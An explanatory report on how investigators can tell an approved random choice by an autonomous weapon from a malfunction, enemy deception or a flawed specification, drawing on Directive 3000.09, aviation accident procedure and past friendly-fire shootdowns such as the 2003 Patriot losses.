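# Telling an unlucky random draw from a design defect when investigating autonomous weapon incidents

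## What investigators have to tell apart

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a US Department of Defense policy usually cited as Directive 3000.09, uses the term in roughly this sense. A designer can make such a weapon do the same thing whenever it meets the same situation, or have it choose at random among several behaviours, each with a fixed probability, so that even an enemy who has studied the weapon cannot predict what it will do next.

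When a weapon with fixed behaviour shoots down a friendly aircraft, investigators look for a broken part, a bug, an enemy trick or a bad rule. If the weapon chooses randomly, they also have to consider whether it did exactly what its approvers had accepted and happened to draw a choice that killed the wrong people. That explanation will sometimes be true, but it is also very convenient for the manufacturer and whoever signed the approval, so investigators need ways to confirm it or rule it out.

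### Why a designer would randomise

The reason comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what an opponent chooses. In each round of a guessing game, a defender guards one of two gates and an attacker picks one, getting in if it is unguarded. A defender who always guards the north gate will lose every round once the attacker notices. Alternating between the gates only delays this, because the attacker can learn that pattern too. Any fixed pattern, however elaborate, has the same weakness if the attacker can watch long enough to work it out.

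Now suppose the defender tosses a weighted coin and guards the north gate with probability p. An attacker who knows p gets in with probability p if he goes south and 1 − p if he goes north, so he picks the gate with the better odds. If the defender guards north 70% of the time, the attacker goes south and succeeds 70% of the time. The defender does best at p = 1/2, where the attacker succeeds half the time at either gate and knowing p doesn't help him. To do better, he would have to predict the individual toss.

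The best odds are often uneven. Suppose a break-in at the north gate does twice the damage of one at the south gate, and the defender guards north with probability p. The attacker's expected damage is 2(1 − p) if he goes north and p if he goes south. These are equal when p = 2/3, so the defender should guard north two times in three. A weapon that picks one behaviour 30% of the time and another 70% of the time may therefore be following a careful calculation, and the uneven split is not a sign of a fault.

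This argument rests on two assumptions that may not hold for weapons. The first is that the enemy can observe and adapt. Against an enemy who cannot, a fixed behaviour would work as well, and the designer could pick the safest one. The second is that the game has only two players. A friendly pilot or a civilian who happens to be present has no moves or payoffs in the game, so harm to them is not counted unless the designer includes it in the payoffs.

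### Variation that nobody chose

Weapons also behave unpredictably for reasons no designer planned. A radar receiver adds electrical noise to every echo, so two measurements of the same aircraft give slightly different positions and speeds. If the software classifies aircraft by whether a score passes a threshold, and this aircraft's score is close to the threshold, the noise alone can change the result from friendly to hostile.

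Computation can vary too. Computers round numbers, and the result depends on the order of the operations. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A processor that splits a long sum among many cores may combine the pieces in a different order on each run, so the same software with the same inputs can produce a value above a threshold on one run and below it on another. The same can happen when messages between two parts of the system arrive in a different order.

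Deliberate randomness differs from both because it is documented. Someone listed the behaviours the weapon may choose among and the probability of each, and an authority accepted that list, the *approved distribution*, when it cleared the weapon for use. The *randomiser* is the component that generates random numbers and uses them to choose a behaviour, and engineers can have it log every choice. Sensor noise has no approved probabilities, and at most the specification sets a tolerance for it. If noise within the tolerance leads to a wrongful shot, investigators have to ask whether the tolerance was acceptable. If the noise exceeds the tolerance, the unit is faulty. The same test applies to variation from rounding and timing, depending on whether the specification allows for it. A manufacturer who explains a shootdown by calling the system "probabilistic" has not said whether the variation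 came from the randomiser, sensor noise, or rounding and timing.

### A hypothetical battery

In an invented example, an air defence battery guards an airbase, and its operators can override it. When the radar shows an approaching aircraft whose flight looks like an attack, the battery sends an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The battery then waits, and fires if no valid answer has come by the end of the wait.

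The wait is either short, say five seconds, or long, say fifteen. If attackers knew the battery always waited fifteen seconds, they could climb above the horizon, launch their missiles after ten and dive out of sight. If they knew it always waited five, they could send cheap decoys and let the battery waste its interceptors before it had time to recognise them. The battery therefore chooses at random, with an approved probability of 30% for the short wait and 70% for the long one.

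A short wait leaves less time to identify a friendly aircraft. The approving authority knew this and accepted an average of one wrongful engagement per 1,000 encounters, where an encounter is any occasion on which the battery tracks an aircraft and must decide whether to fire. The risk may be far higher in particular situations. Short waits are routine, since the battery will draw one in about 300 of every 1,000 encounters, nearly always without harming a friendly aircraft. A harmful draw is "unlucky" because it coincides with something else, such as an aircraft that is slow to answer.

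### One shootdown, four explanations

One evening the battery shoots down a friendly transport aircraft on its way home. The log records a short wait and a valid IFF answer that arrived eight seconds after the query, three seconds after the battery fired. The crew would have lived if the battery had used the long wait.

This could be a *sanctioned draw*, in which a weapon working as specified picks a behaviour at random from the approved distribution. In that case, the transport really was descending fast and steeply, its answer was late, which seldom happens, and the randomiser picked the short wait, as it does three times in ten.

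The battery may instead have had a *malfunction*, meaning that it departed from its specification. Perhaps this unit's randomiser had jammed and picked the short wait every time for a week. Or perhaps a programmer had swapped the two probabilities, so that every battery of this model was taking the short wait 70% of the time. Both are malfunctions, but only the jam can be fixed by repairing one battery.

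*Deception* would mean that an adversary deliberately supplied false inputs. The transport would have been descending gently along its usual route while an enemy transmitter produced false radar returns that made it look like a diving attacker. The battery would have applied its rules correctly to those false returns.

The remaining explanation is a *flawed specification*, which the weapon followed correctly but nobody should have approved. Suppose transports come into this base steeply every evening to avoid ground fire, and their answers regularly take more than five seconds. Anyone who had checked the traffic would have seen that a short wait was dangerous there.

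A *design defect* here means a fault that every copy of the weapon has, which is why it matters for the rest of the fleet. The flawed specification and the swapped probabilities are both design defects. The jammed randomiser is one only if the part's design causes it to jam.

### Why one verdict is not enough

Investigators usually cannot settle on just one of the four explanations, because they overlap. Suppose that the enemy did supply false radar returns, and that the battery properly drew the short wait. A long wait would have left time for the transport's answer, even with the false returns. Without the false returns, the battery would have had no reason to consider firing. The loss therefore required both the false returns and the short wait. Accident investigators call such conditions *contributory factors* because each made the accident more likely, but neither was its only cause.

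Even a proven malfunction may have made no difference. If the randomiser jammed on the short wait, the jam must be fixed, but there is a 30% chance that a working randomiser would also have picked the short wait and the transport would have been shot down anyway.

The inquiry therefore has to answer four separate questions. Was the randomiser working, and did it make this choice using the approved probabilities? Did this unit's hardware and code match what the authority had cleared? Did its sensors and radios receive accurate information? Should anyone have approved a weapon specified to behave this way in this place? Several versions of the evening show how the answers can combine.

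| What happened | Draw | Build | Inputs | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short wait drawn properly; the late answer was a rare event | Genuine | As specified | True | Sound |
| Randomiser jammed on the short wait | Not genuine | Faulty | True | Sound |
| Short wait drawn properly; the answer came in time, but a faulty IFF receiver registered it late | Genuine | Faulty | True | Sound |
| Short wait drawn properly; enemy supplied false radar returns | Genuine | As specified | False | Sound |
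| Short wait drawn properly; late answers were routine at this base | Genuine | As specified | True | Flawed |
| Late answers were routine, and the enemy supplied false returns as well | Genuine | As specified | False | Flawed |

The draw is genuine in five of these six cases. Manufacturers will most readily offer proof that the randomiser worked, but this rules out only the jammed randomiser. Investigators also need good answers in the other three columns before they can conclude that an incident was a sanctioned draw and nothing more.

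### Where Directive 3000.09 leaves a sanctioned draw

Two glossary entries in the 2023 directive give investigators some help here. An *unintended engagement* is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent permit. The loss of the transport is an unintended engagement under all four explanations, since nobody meant to shoot at it.

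Whether it is also a *failure* is harder to say. The Department of Defense uses that word for an actual or perceived loss or degradation of intended functionality, or for a system's inability "to perform as intended or designed". Its list of possible causes includes human ones, such as operator error and poor interaction between people and machine, as well as malfunctions, coding errors and degraded communications. It also includes enemy actions, such as cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing (counterfeit signals) and decoys, and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The list does not include a random choice made as approved. It also omits a specification that the weapon followed correctly but that nobody should have approved, although one could try to classify that as human error.

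The list is explicitly open-ended, so the omission does not settle whether a sanctioned draw is a failure. In 2012, the Federation of American Scientists, reporting on the first version of the directive, quoted a list that began in much the same way and was equally open. The definition can be read either way, since the battery performed as "designed" but no commander "intended" the result, and the definition uses both words.

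The sentence after the list is more useful. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The department adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never firing. A rate such as one wrongful engagement per 1,000 encounters fits that language, though the directive gives no figure. Because the measure is unintended engagements, a harmful sanctioned draw counts towards the acceptable level whatever investigators call it. They can leave the word "failure" to the lawyers and ask whether the level was acceptable and whether the weapon stayed within it.

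Investigators may have some trouble finding out who decided to accept a short wait 30% of the time. Under the directive, three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different three must approve it again before fielding. Before development, the officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets. But the directive exempts weapons that defend crewed installations against sudden or massed attacks, as long as operators supervise them and the targets are materiel. The battery at the airbase appears to be exempt. It would still need testing and legal review, but the decision about the short wait might never have reached the senior officials.

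The directive, however, defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Five seconds is very little time to notice a mistake, understand it and press a button. An investigator could reasonably question whether a battery that gives its crew only five seconds in three encounters out of ten belonged in the exempt category. That question concerns the specification, so examining the randomiser won't answer it.

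### The update ordered in 2026

This text may not be in force much longer. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a general policy on artificial intelligence in national security. It required the defence secretary to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The 90 days ended on 3 September.

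It is unclear whether the update has appeared, so the 2023 wording is the latest that anyone can quote with confidence. News searches up to early December 2026 found no new version, though the Pentagon could have issued one without much coverage. Commentators writing after the order treated the update as still to come. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for tightening the existing definitions. On 2 December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the department's plans for a new command for drones and robotic weapons and did not mention a revised directive. This omission is weak evidence, since the leaked memo was about milestones and appointments.

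The memorandum does not mention deliberate randomness, and its definitions have the same gap as the directive's. "AI incident response" covers the handling of degraded performance and lost data, including technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks. If a battery drew a short wait exactly as approved, its performance has not degraded. "Reliability" is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. A battery that keeps to its 30% and its one in 1,000 could meet that standard even on the evening it destroyed the transport.

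*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the update extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that directs other weapons by merging sensor feeds, assigning targets and timing strikes. If the Pentagon agreed, the directive would cover a randomiser inside a command network as clearly as one inside a launcher. Investigators asking about the build would then have to examine that network as well as the battery that fired.

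### The evidence to hand

Political interest in military AI errors is growing. Briseño (2026) reports in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials in September 2026, concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that faulty operations might have resulted. But it is unclear whether any public inquiry has dealt with a weapon built to choose at random. The evidence on how to investigate one comes from analogous cases, such as aviation accidents and the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Investigators can learn a good deal from those cases about faulty builds, misleading inputs and bad specifications, but much less about random draws, for which they will have to rely on the weapon's own records and on statistics.

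## How aviation and military boards investigate accidents

Civil aviation has the most detailed procedure for investigating why a machine killed people. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, sets out this procedure. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, published the current edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation*, in 2024. The convention does not cover military aircraft, so it would not bind anyone investigating the battery's shootdown of a military transport. Military boards use many of the same methods as civil investigators, but differ from them on who may see the evidence and what it is for.

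### A civil investigation, step by step

The state where the aircraft came down normally runs the investigation, through an authority independent of its aviation regulator. The authority must first protect the evidence by recording anything that might disappear and letting only qualified people handle the flight recorders. An investigator-in-charge takes control of the wreckage and has the recorders read without delay. For the battery, the equivalent evidence would be the decision log, the stored random numbers, the radar recording and an exact copy of the software. Restarting the battery to see whether it still works may overwrite some of this evidence.

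The states that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft may each send a representative, and the manufacturer can propose advisers to accompany them. They may examine the wreckage, attend tests and join the discussion of causes. The manufacturer therefore helps investigate whether its own product was at fault, which is hard to avoid because few outsiders understand the design well enough. ICAO's rules limit the risk by keeping the investigator-in-charge in control and requiring the representatives to hand over all relevant information they have. In the United States, where the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil accidents, companies can propose findings in writing. The board's members decide, and for major accidents they may vote at a public meeting, a process described in the U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-206(I)* (2004).

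The final report has four parts: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The analysis may use only facts documented in the first part, so a reader can check where each conclusion came from. Before publishing, the investigating state sends a draft to the other states involved, which usually have 30 days to comment and can ask for 60. The investigating state must either amend the draft to reflect a comment or, if the commenting state prefers, append the comment to the report. A manufacturer that still disputes a technical finding can therefore have its objection published through its own state, but it cannot veto the finding.

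ICAO expects the final report to be published within twelve months if possible. If it takes longer, ICAO expects a public progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. If significant new evidence emerges after the investigation closes, the state that conducted it must reopen it.

### Why the purpose is prevention

Under Annex 13, an investigation's only objective is to prevent further accidents. Courts and disciplinary bodies can pursue blame in separate proceedings. They are kept separate because an engineer who expects his statement to reach a prosecutor will say as little as he can, and what he leaves out may lead to another fatal accident. ICAO therefore protects witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and the investigators' own analysis from other uses, unless a designated authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the likely harm to investigations.

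In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) bars anyone from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, partly to keep the board from exerting undue influence on litigation.

This arrangement can frustrate bereaved families, who may want to know who was responsible but get a list of safety recommendations. It suits random weapons well, though, because a board concerned with prevention still has to ask whether the same thing will happen again, even when the random draw was within what the weapon's approvers had agreed to. An inquiry that had to find someone culpable might stop once it established that the draw was approved.

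### Probable cause and contributory factors

The NTSB concludes with a "probable cause", usually a sentence or two naming what most directly produced the accident, and may add contributory factors. ICAO lets states report causes, contributory factors or both, and asks for deeper systemic ones as well as immediate ones. It defines a contributory factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, and says that identifying one does not imply fault.

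That definition works well for random choices. Given the transport's late answer, a battery working as specified had a 30% chance of shooting it down. If the designer had left out the short wait, the chance would have been zero. The short wait was therefore a contributory factor, even though the draw was authorized. The board can say so without first deciding whether anyone was wrong to approve the short wait.

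A jammed randomiser also counts as a contributing factor, because it raised the chance from 30% to 100%. A board that had to choose one probable cause might write "the battery drew a short wait" and leave readers thinking that chance explained everything. A list of contributing factors is less satisfying to read, but it identifies problems that more people can fix.

### Two military investigations of one loss

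The US military often investigates the same accident twice. One of these, the safety investigation, looks for the cause so that the services can prevent a repeat. Its investigators may promise confidentiality to witnesses and to contractors who designed or built the equipment. *The DoD Safety Privilege*, an article in the US Air Force safety magazine *The Mobility Forum*, traces this arrangement to the Cold War, when the Department of Defense created a type of report that was only for preventing mishaps and was closed to the public and to disciplinary authorities.

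A separate accident or command investigation produces the account that outsiders can read. It gathers evidence for claims, lawsuits and discipline, and its witnesses get no promise of confidentiality. Allies may also hold their own inquiries, as Britain did after an American Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado in 2003.

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 6055.07* (2011, amended 2019) sets the overall rules and has a separate enclosure on friendly fire. The Department of the Air Force applies these rules to safety investigations through its instruction 91-204. The U.S. Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019), numbered 51-307, covers the releasable account. The service certified that-rule's European and African supplement as current in November 2025. The other services have their own procedures. In the Marine Corps, for example, administrative investigations under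 the Judge Advocate General's manual run alongside safety investigations, according to the Semper Admin Portal, an online guide to the rules.

Confidentiality could keep evidence of a design defect from the public after a shootdown by the battery. An engineer might tell the safety board in confidence that his team knew late IFF answers were common at some bases. The military can use this to change the specification everywhere, but the public report may not mention it unless the accident board finds the same thing independently, so readers might see only that the randomiser worked. The log and the random numbers are facts, however, and the safety board should pass them on even where it keeps its interpretation private.

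### How sure a board must be

US Air Force accident boards have moved from requiring *clear and convincing evidence* of a cause towards a considerably lower standard, the *preponderance of the evidence*, which means that something is more likely true than not. Before 2015, an Air Force rule had already adopted preponderance for factors that substantially contributed to an accident. The Air Force revised the standard for the board president's opinion in 2015, and presidents now commonly state causes by a preponderance too.

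Even the lower standard of "more likely than not" is hard to meet for a finding that an incident was only a sanctioned draw, because the draw, the build, the inputs and the specification must all be in order. If a board is 80% sure of each, and the four are independent, it should be only about 41% sure of all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). To be more than 50% sure of all four, it would need to be just over 84% sure of each. The four may not be independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But a board that tests each question separately against "more likely than not" can easily accept a combined finding that is probably false.

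Section 2254 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Treatment of reports of aircraft accident investigations*, requires investigators to give their opinion on the cause of an accident if the evidence is sufficient. If it is not, they must describe any factors that, in their opinion, substantially contributed to the accident or caused it.

The same section bars courts from treating those opinions as evidence or as an admission of liability in any civil or criminal case arising from the accident. A widow suing the battery's manufacturer could not use the board's opinion in court, but the section does not bar the underlying facts, such as those in the log.

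The protection applies only to accidents involving an aircraft under a military department's jurisdiction. It would cover the loss of an Air Force transport plane, but not an incident in which an autonomous ground weapon killed people in a lorry. Any limit on using the investigators' opinion about that incident would have to come from another rule.

### Checking a board's work: the 1994 Black Hawk inquiry

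On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The lead pilot had mistaken them for Iraqi Hind helicopters. A commander started a safety investigation that day, but it stopped after the defence secretary ordered an accident investigation, which would make more information public.

The accident board heard 137 witnesses and reported in six weeks. Its president, an Air Force general, described a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force's headquarters, continued with mistakes by the crew of an AWACS (a radar aircraft meant to track friendly flights), and ended with the misidentification.

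Congress later asked its audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), to examine the inquiry. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) concluded that the board had preserved the evidence properly but made three significant errors or omissions. One concerned IFF. The helicopters were using a code meant for outside the patrol zone, and the board's president attributed the lack of an answer to the fighters in that mode to this.

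An Air Force task force then reviewed the equipment settings that the lead pilot had described. On some of his attempts, the fighter should have displayed any reply, whatever its code. The AWACS was receiving friendly replies from the same helicopters at the time. The board already had the pilot's testimony but had reported only three of the four attempts he described, leaving out one that should have worked. The wrong code was an error, but it did not explain the missing replies, and neither the Air Force nor GAO could find the cause.

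The helicopters also had an encrypted IFF mode, which gave the lead pilot a friendly response for about a second and then stopped responding. The board's president wrote that the reason "cannot be established" and listed five possibilities, including that both helicopters had the wrong codes loaded. Tests of the transponders, the radios that answer IFF queries, did not settle the question because the crash had destroyed one and damaged the other. The Army's commander in Europe objected that nothing in the board's report supported the wrong-code explanation, and the board attached his objection. His objection was reasonable, because listing a possible explanation can imply that someone made a mistake even when there is no evidence of one.

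The other two problems concerned an officer aboard the AWACS. The board did not discuss the pilots' duty to report unidentified aircraft to him, and it repeated a former commander's inaccurate claim that the officer had no decision-making authority. GAO thought that fixing all three problems would not have changed the overall conclusion, but could have influenced disciplinary action. One commander relied on the board's report when he charged the second F-15 pilot, although the Air Force later dropped the charges. Of the 14 officers the services investigated, only one went before a court-martial, which acquitted him.

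GAO's review was limited because the Pentagon would not let it interview the officers who had handled the disciplinary cases. But GAO could still test the board's reasoning years later, because the board had kept the testimony, equipment tests and tapes. If investigators of a weapon that makes random choices publish only the sentence "the randomiser worked", nobody will be able to test their reasoning.

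### The Boeing 737 rudder

Investigators sometimes recover the evidence intact and still cannot determine the cause. On 3 March 1991, United Airlines Flight 585, a Boeing 737, rolled to the right and dived into the ground while approaching Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people aboard. The flight recorder had stored only five kinds of data, which did not include the position of the rudder, the hinged surface on the tail that swings the nose left or right.

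In its 1992 report, the NTSB could not determine the cause, but it considered two explanations most likely. One was a fault in the flight controls. Crews had reported unexplained rudder movements on the same aircraft shortly before the crash, but the board believed that the pilots could easily have countered any rudder fault it had found by using the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll. The other was a rotor, a violent horizontal whirl of air that can form when strong wind crosses mountains. The weather was right for rotors that day, but too little was known about them to say whether one could have caused the crash.

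An atmospheric rotor would have been bad luck for one aircraft, much like an unlucky random draw, but a rudder fault might be present in every 737, as a design defect would be.

On 8 September 1994, USAir Flight 427, another 737, flew through the turbulent wake of an airliner near Pittsburgh, rolled left and crashed, killing all 132 people aboard. Investigators concluded from the recorded heading and other data that the rudder had swung as far as it could go, but a startled pilot stamping on the left pedal could have produced the same motion. Flight tests in 1995 showed that the ailerons could not overcome a fully deflected rudder below a certain speed, which ruled out one of the earlier report's assumptions. USAir 427 had been flying close to that speed.

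On 9 June 1996, Eastwind Airlines Flight 517 was approaching Richmond, Virginia, when it suddenly yawed and rolled to the right. The captain pushed the opposite rudder pedal, which felt unusually stiff, and used the ailerons and uneven engine power to hold the aircraft. It was flying at about 250 knots, fast enough for the ailerons to counter the rudder, and he landed safely. Investigators could now ask a pilot how the pedal had felt and test an undamaged aircraft.

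Investigators still had to explain how a rudder could move against the pilot's command. In the 737, a hydraulic unit moved the rudder, and a valve with two cylindrical slides, one inside the other, directed the fluid. When investigators chilled the unit from USAir 427 and pumped hot hydraulic fluid into it, the outer slide jammed. Engineers studying the results realised that if the outer slide jammed in certain positions, a hard push on the pedal could force the inner slide past its normal stop. The fluid would then flow the wrong way, and a pilot who pushed the right pedal would get left rudder.

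In its 1999 report on USAir 427, the NTSB concluded that a jammed servo valve had most likely moved the rudder opposite to the pilots' command. In 2001, ten years after the crash of United 585, it issued a revised report on that accident and gave the same probable cause.

The evidence was still indirect. The laboratory test was harsher than normal flight conditions, and investigators found no marks proving that the valves had jammed in the air. Boeing argued during the USAir inquiry that the pilot might have pushed the wrong pedal and held it. The NTSB rejected this after comparing simulations with the recorder data and analysing the sounds of the first officer straining, which suggested that he was pushing against a pedal that would not give. It kept the words "most likely" in its finding, which seems about right given the evidence.

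The second crash made a shared fault more plausible, but the pilot remained a possible cause. The Eastwind captain's account made that less likely, and the valve test showed how such a fault could occur. Investigators of the battery should look for similar evidence. Another wrongful shootdown might be informative, though the probability of repeated events is easy to miscalculate, as discussed later. Near misses, such as evenings when the battery drew a short wait and an operator stopped it just in time, could be more useful because the operators can describe what they saw and engineers can examine equipment that still works.

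### When "undetermined" is the right answer

In 1992 the NTSB said it could not determine why United 585 crashed, which looks better in hindsight than a confident answer would have. The weather favoured a rotor, and the NTSB had no proof of a rudder fault. If it had blamed a rotor for lack of a better explanation, airlines and regulators would have had less reason to keep examining the rudder valve.

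A board should call the cause "undetermined" when at least two explanations fit the evidence and no available test can separate them. It should not use this finding to avoid running a test. It should report what it ruled out and what evidence would settle the question, so that someone can recognise that evidence when it turns up. Suppose the battery's log survived but the radar recording did not. The board might establish that the draw was genuine and the build matched its specification, but be unable to tell whether the transport really dived or an enemy faked its radar returns. It should then leave the cause undetermined between a sanctioned draw and deception.

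Investigators should not attribute an accident to bad luck by default. Failing to find a fault in the battery is weak evidence that it had none, especially if the crash or a restart destroyed the relevant records. A manufacturer may reasonably complain that a finding of "undetermined" leaves its product under suspicion indefinitely, but the remedy is to record more data in future. After the rudder accidents, the NTSB pressed for recorders that would store rudder and pedal positions. Those data would have quickly shown what investigators took years to infer.

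### Restricting a fleet before the cause is known

Work to make a weapon safer can begin before investigators reach a finding. ICAO requires investigators to recommend urgent preventive action at any stage, and the state receiving a recommendation must reply within 90 days with what it has done or why it will not act. Segura writes in *How Privileged Safety Information Safeguards Mission Readiness* that US Air Force mishaps may disrupt operations until investigators identify the cause and the service has a plan to prevent a repeat.

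Regulators and commanders also made safety changes before investigators reported. In late 1996, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to test the 737's rudder units repeatedly, and in 1997 it ordered them to fit redesigned valves. The NTSB did not publish its conclusion on USAir 427 until 1999. The day after the Black Hawk shootdown, six weeks before the board reported, commanders began tightening the rules for engaging Iraqi helicopters, as GAO recorded. They also required a spoken confirmation that each coalition aircraft's encrypted IFF was working before it entered the zone.

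Commanders could restrict the hypothetical battery just as quickly by switching every copy to the long wait. This would prevent another loss like the transport's, whether the cause was a sanctioned draw, a jam or a dangerous specification. But it would also give attackers a predictable fifteen seconds, which the designer was trying to avoid. A commander expecting an attack that night might therefore prefer to keep the random wait and close the steep approach route to friendly aircraft. Either way, technicians should copy the software, settings and logs first, because changing the weapon can erase evidence of what was wrong with it.

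## What inquiries into air defence shootdowns found

The closest precedents for the battery are the shootdowns of two aircraft by American Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot is a ground-based missile system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by computer and can fire with little human involvement. British and American investigators examined the first loss at the same time and shared evidence, but explained it differently.

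### The loss of Tornado ZG710

RAF Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003. Accounts differ on the date because it was still 22 March in Britain. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings.

Ground crew had tested the Tornado's IFF before engine start, and it worked. On the way back from Iraq, the pilot and navigator did their checks, noted that the IFF switches were in the right positions, and followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet.

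A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The symbol on its radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen instantly.

Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The Tornado's failure to reply had therefore already contributed to the label on the display. A crew that treated the label and the missing reply as separate signs of an attack would have counted some of the evidence twice.

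The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. It ruled out external damage and found that the navigator had not switched the set off, by accident or on purpose. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault, but the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission.

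### What the RAF board blamed

The immediate cause was plain, since a Patriot missile had destroyed the aircraft. The board then listed eight contributory factors.

| Factor | What the RAF board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world |
| Rules of engagement | The rules were too weak to stop a crew firing on a friendly aircraft with the wrong label |
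| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
| Isolated battery | Its communications equipment was still on the way from the US, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture |
| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded |
| The Tornado's IFF | The set had a fault unknown to the aircrew |
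| Routes and airspace control | Planners had not taken the Patriots' positions and likely arcs of fire into account |
| Orders and instructions | The guidance for aircrew on flying without IFF was misleading |

The board called the isolated battery's operation "autonomous" because the crew had no direct links to its headquarters, not because the weapon was choosing targets by itself.

The classification criteria are the clearest example of a flawed specification. Patriot applied them correctly, and a Tornado beginning an ordinary descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. A designer could have had a reason to make them broad, since tighter criteria might miss an unfamiliar missile. But an army that knows which enemy it is about to fight can accept more of that risk.

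The battery's lack of Mode 1 codes is a less convincing factor, although the board concluded that it made the accident more likely. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form, was working, and a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented both the label and the shot. Mode 1 codes would therefore have helped only if the Tornado's fault affected Mode 4 alone. If a power failure had disabled its whole IFF set, it could not have replied in Mode 1 either.

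The board said that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but it did not specify how long a delay would have been enough. Of the board's remarks, this is the most relevant to a weapon that chooses how long to wait.

It is also unclear how long the Patriot crew in the Tornado case could have waited. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led a study of Patriot crews after the shootdowns. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) put the decision time at less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around the soldiers who use it.) The RAF's figure was one minute. The two figures may start from different moments, such as when the track appeared and when the crew had to act on it. A fifteen-second wait like the battery's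 would fit into a minute but not into ten seconds. Investigators of the battery would need a timestamp for each step to avoid the same confusion.

### The American conclusion

US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, published a much shorter explanation. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command's board found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence, following existing procedures and rules of engagement. Officials said that Patriot misidentified the Tornado because the jet's transponder had failed. They found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

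The RAF board also found that the crew had complied with the rules for engaging anti-radiation missiles, but it concluded that those rules were not good enough. Central Command's public account reported the crew's compliance without questioning the rules, and the only defect it mentioned was in the British aircraft.

National loyalty may have influenced both lists. Five of the RAF's eight factors concerned Patriot and the Americans who operated it. But the RAF board also criticised the Tornado's IFF and the instructions to aircrew, so it did not blame only its ally. The US Army was harsher in private than Central Command was in public. In a classified report that Hawley quoted, an Army board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

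A manufacturer that defended the hypothetical battery by showing that its random draw was genuine would be relying on compliance, as Central Command did.

### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an extra check before Patriot fired again. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode, in which it normally fires at a qualifying target unless an operator stops it, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

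In early April the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains that Patriot radars placed close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like missile trajectories.

The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher therefore fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a missile near the predicted position but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the strike killed the pilot.

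This accident doesn't fit neatly under any one of the four explanations. The track was false, but no enemy had supplied it, so this was not deception. The loss of flight PS752, discussed later, also involved false inputs without an enemy. The interference arose between working radars, so it looks more like a flaw in how the Army specified and positioned them than a malfunction in any one radar. Chance also played a part, since the interceptor would have found nothing if the F/A-18 had been somewhere else, but nobody had recorded and approved a probability for this.

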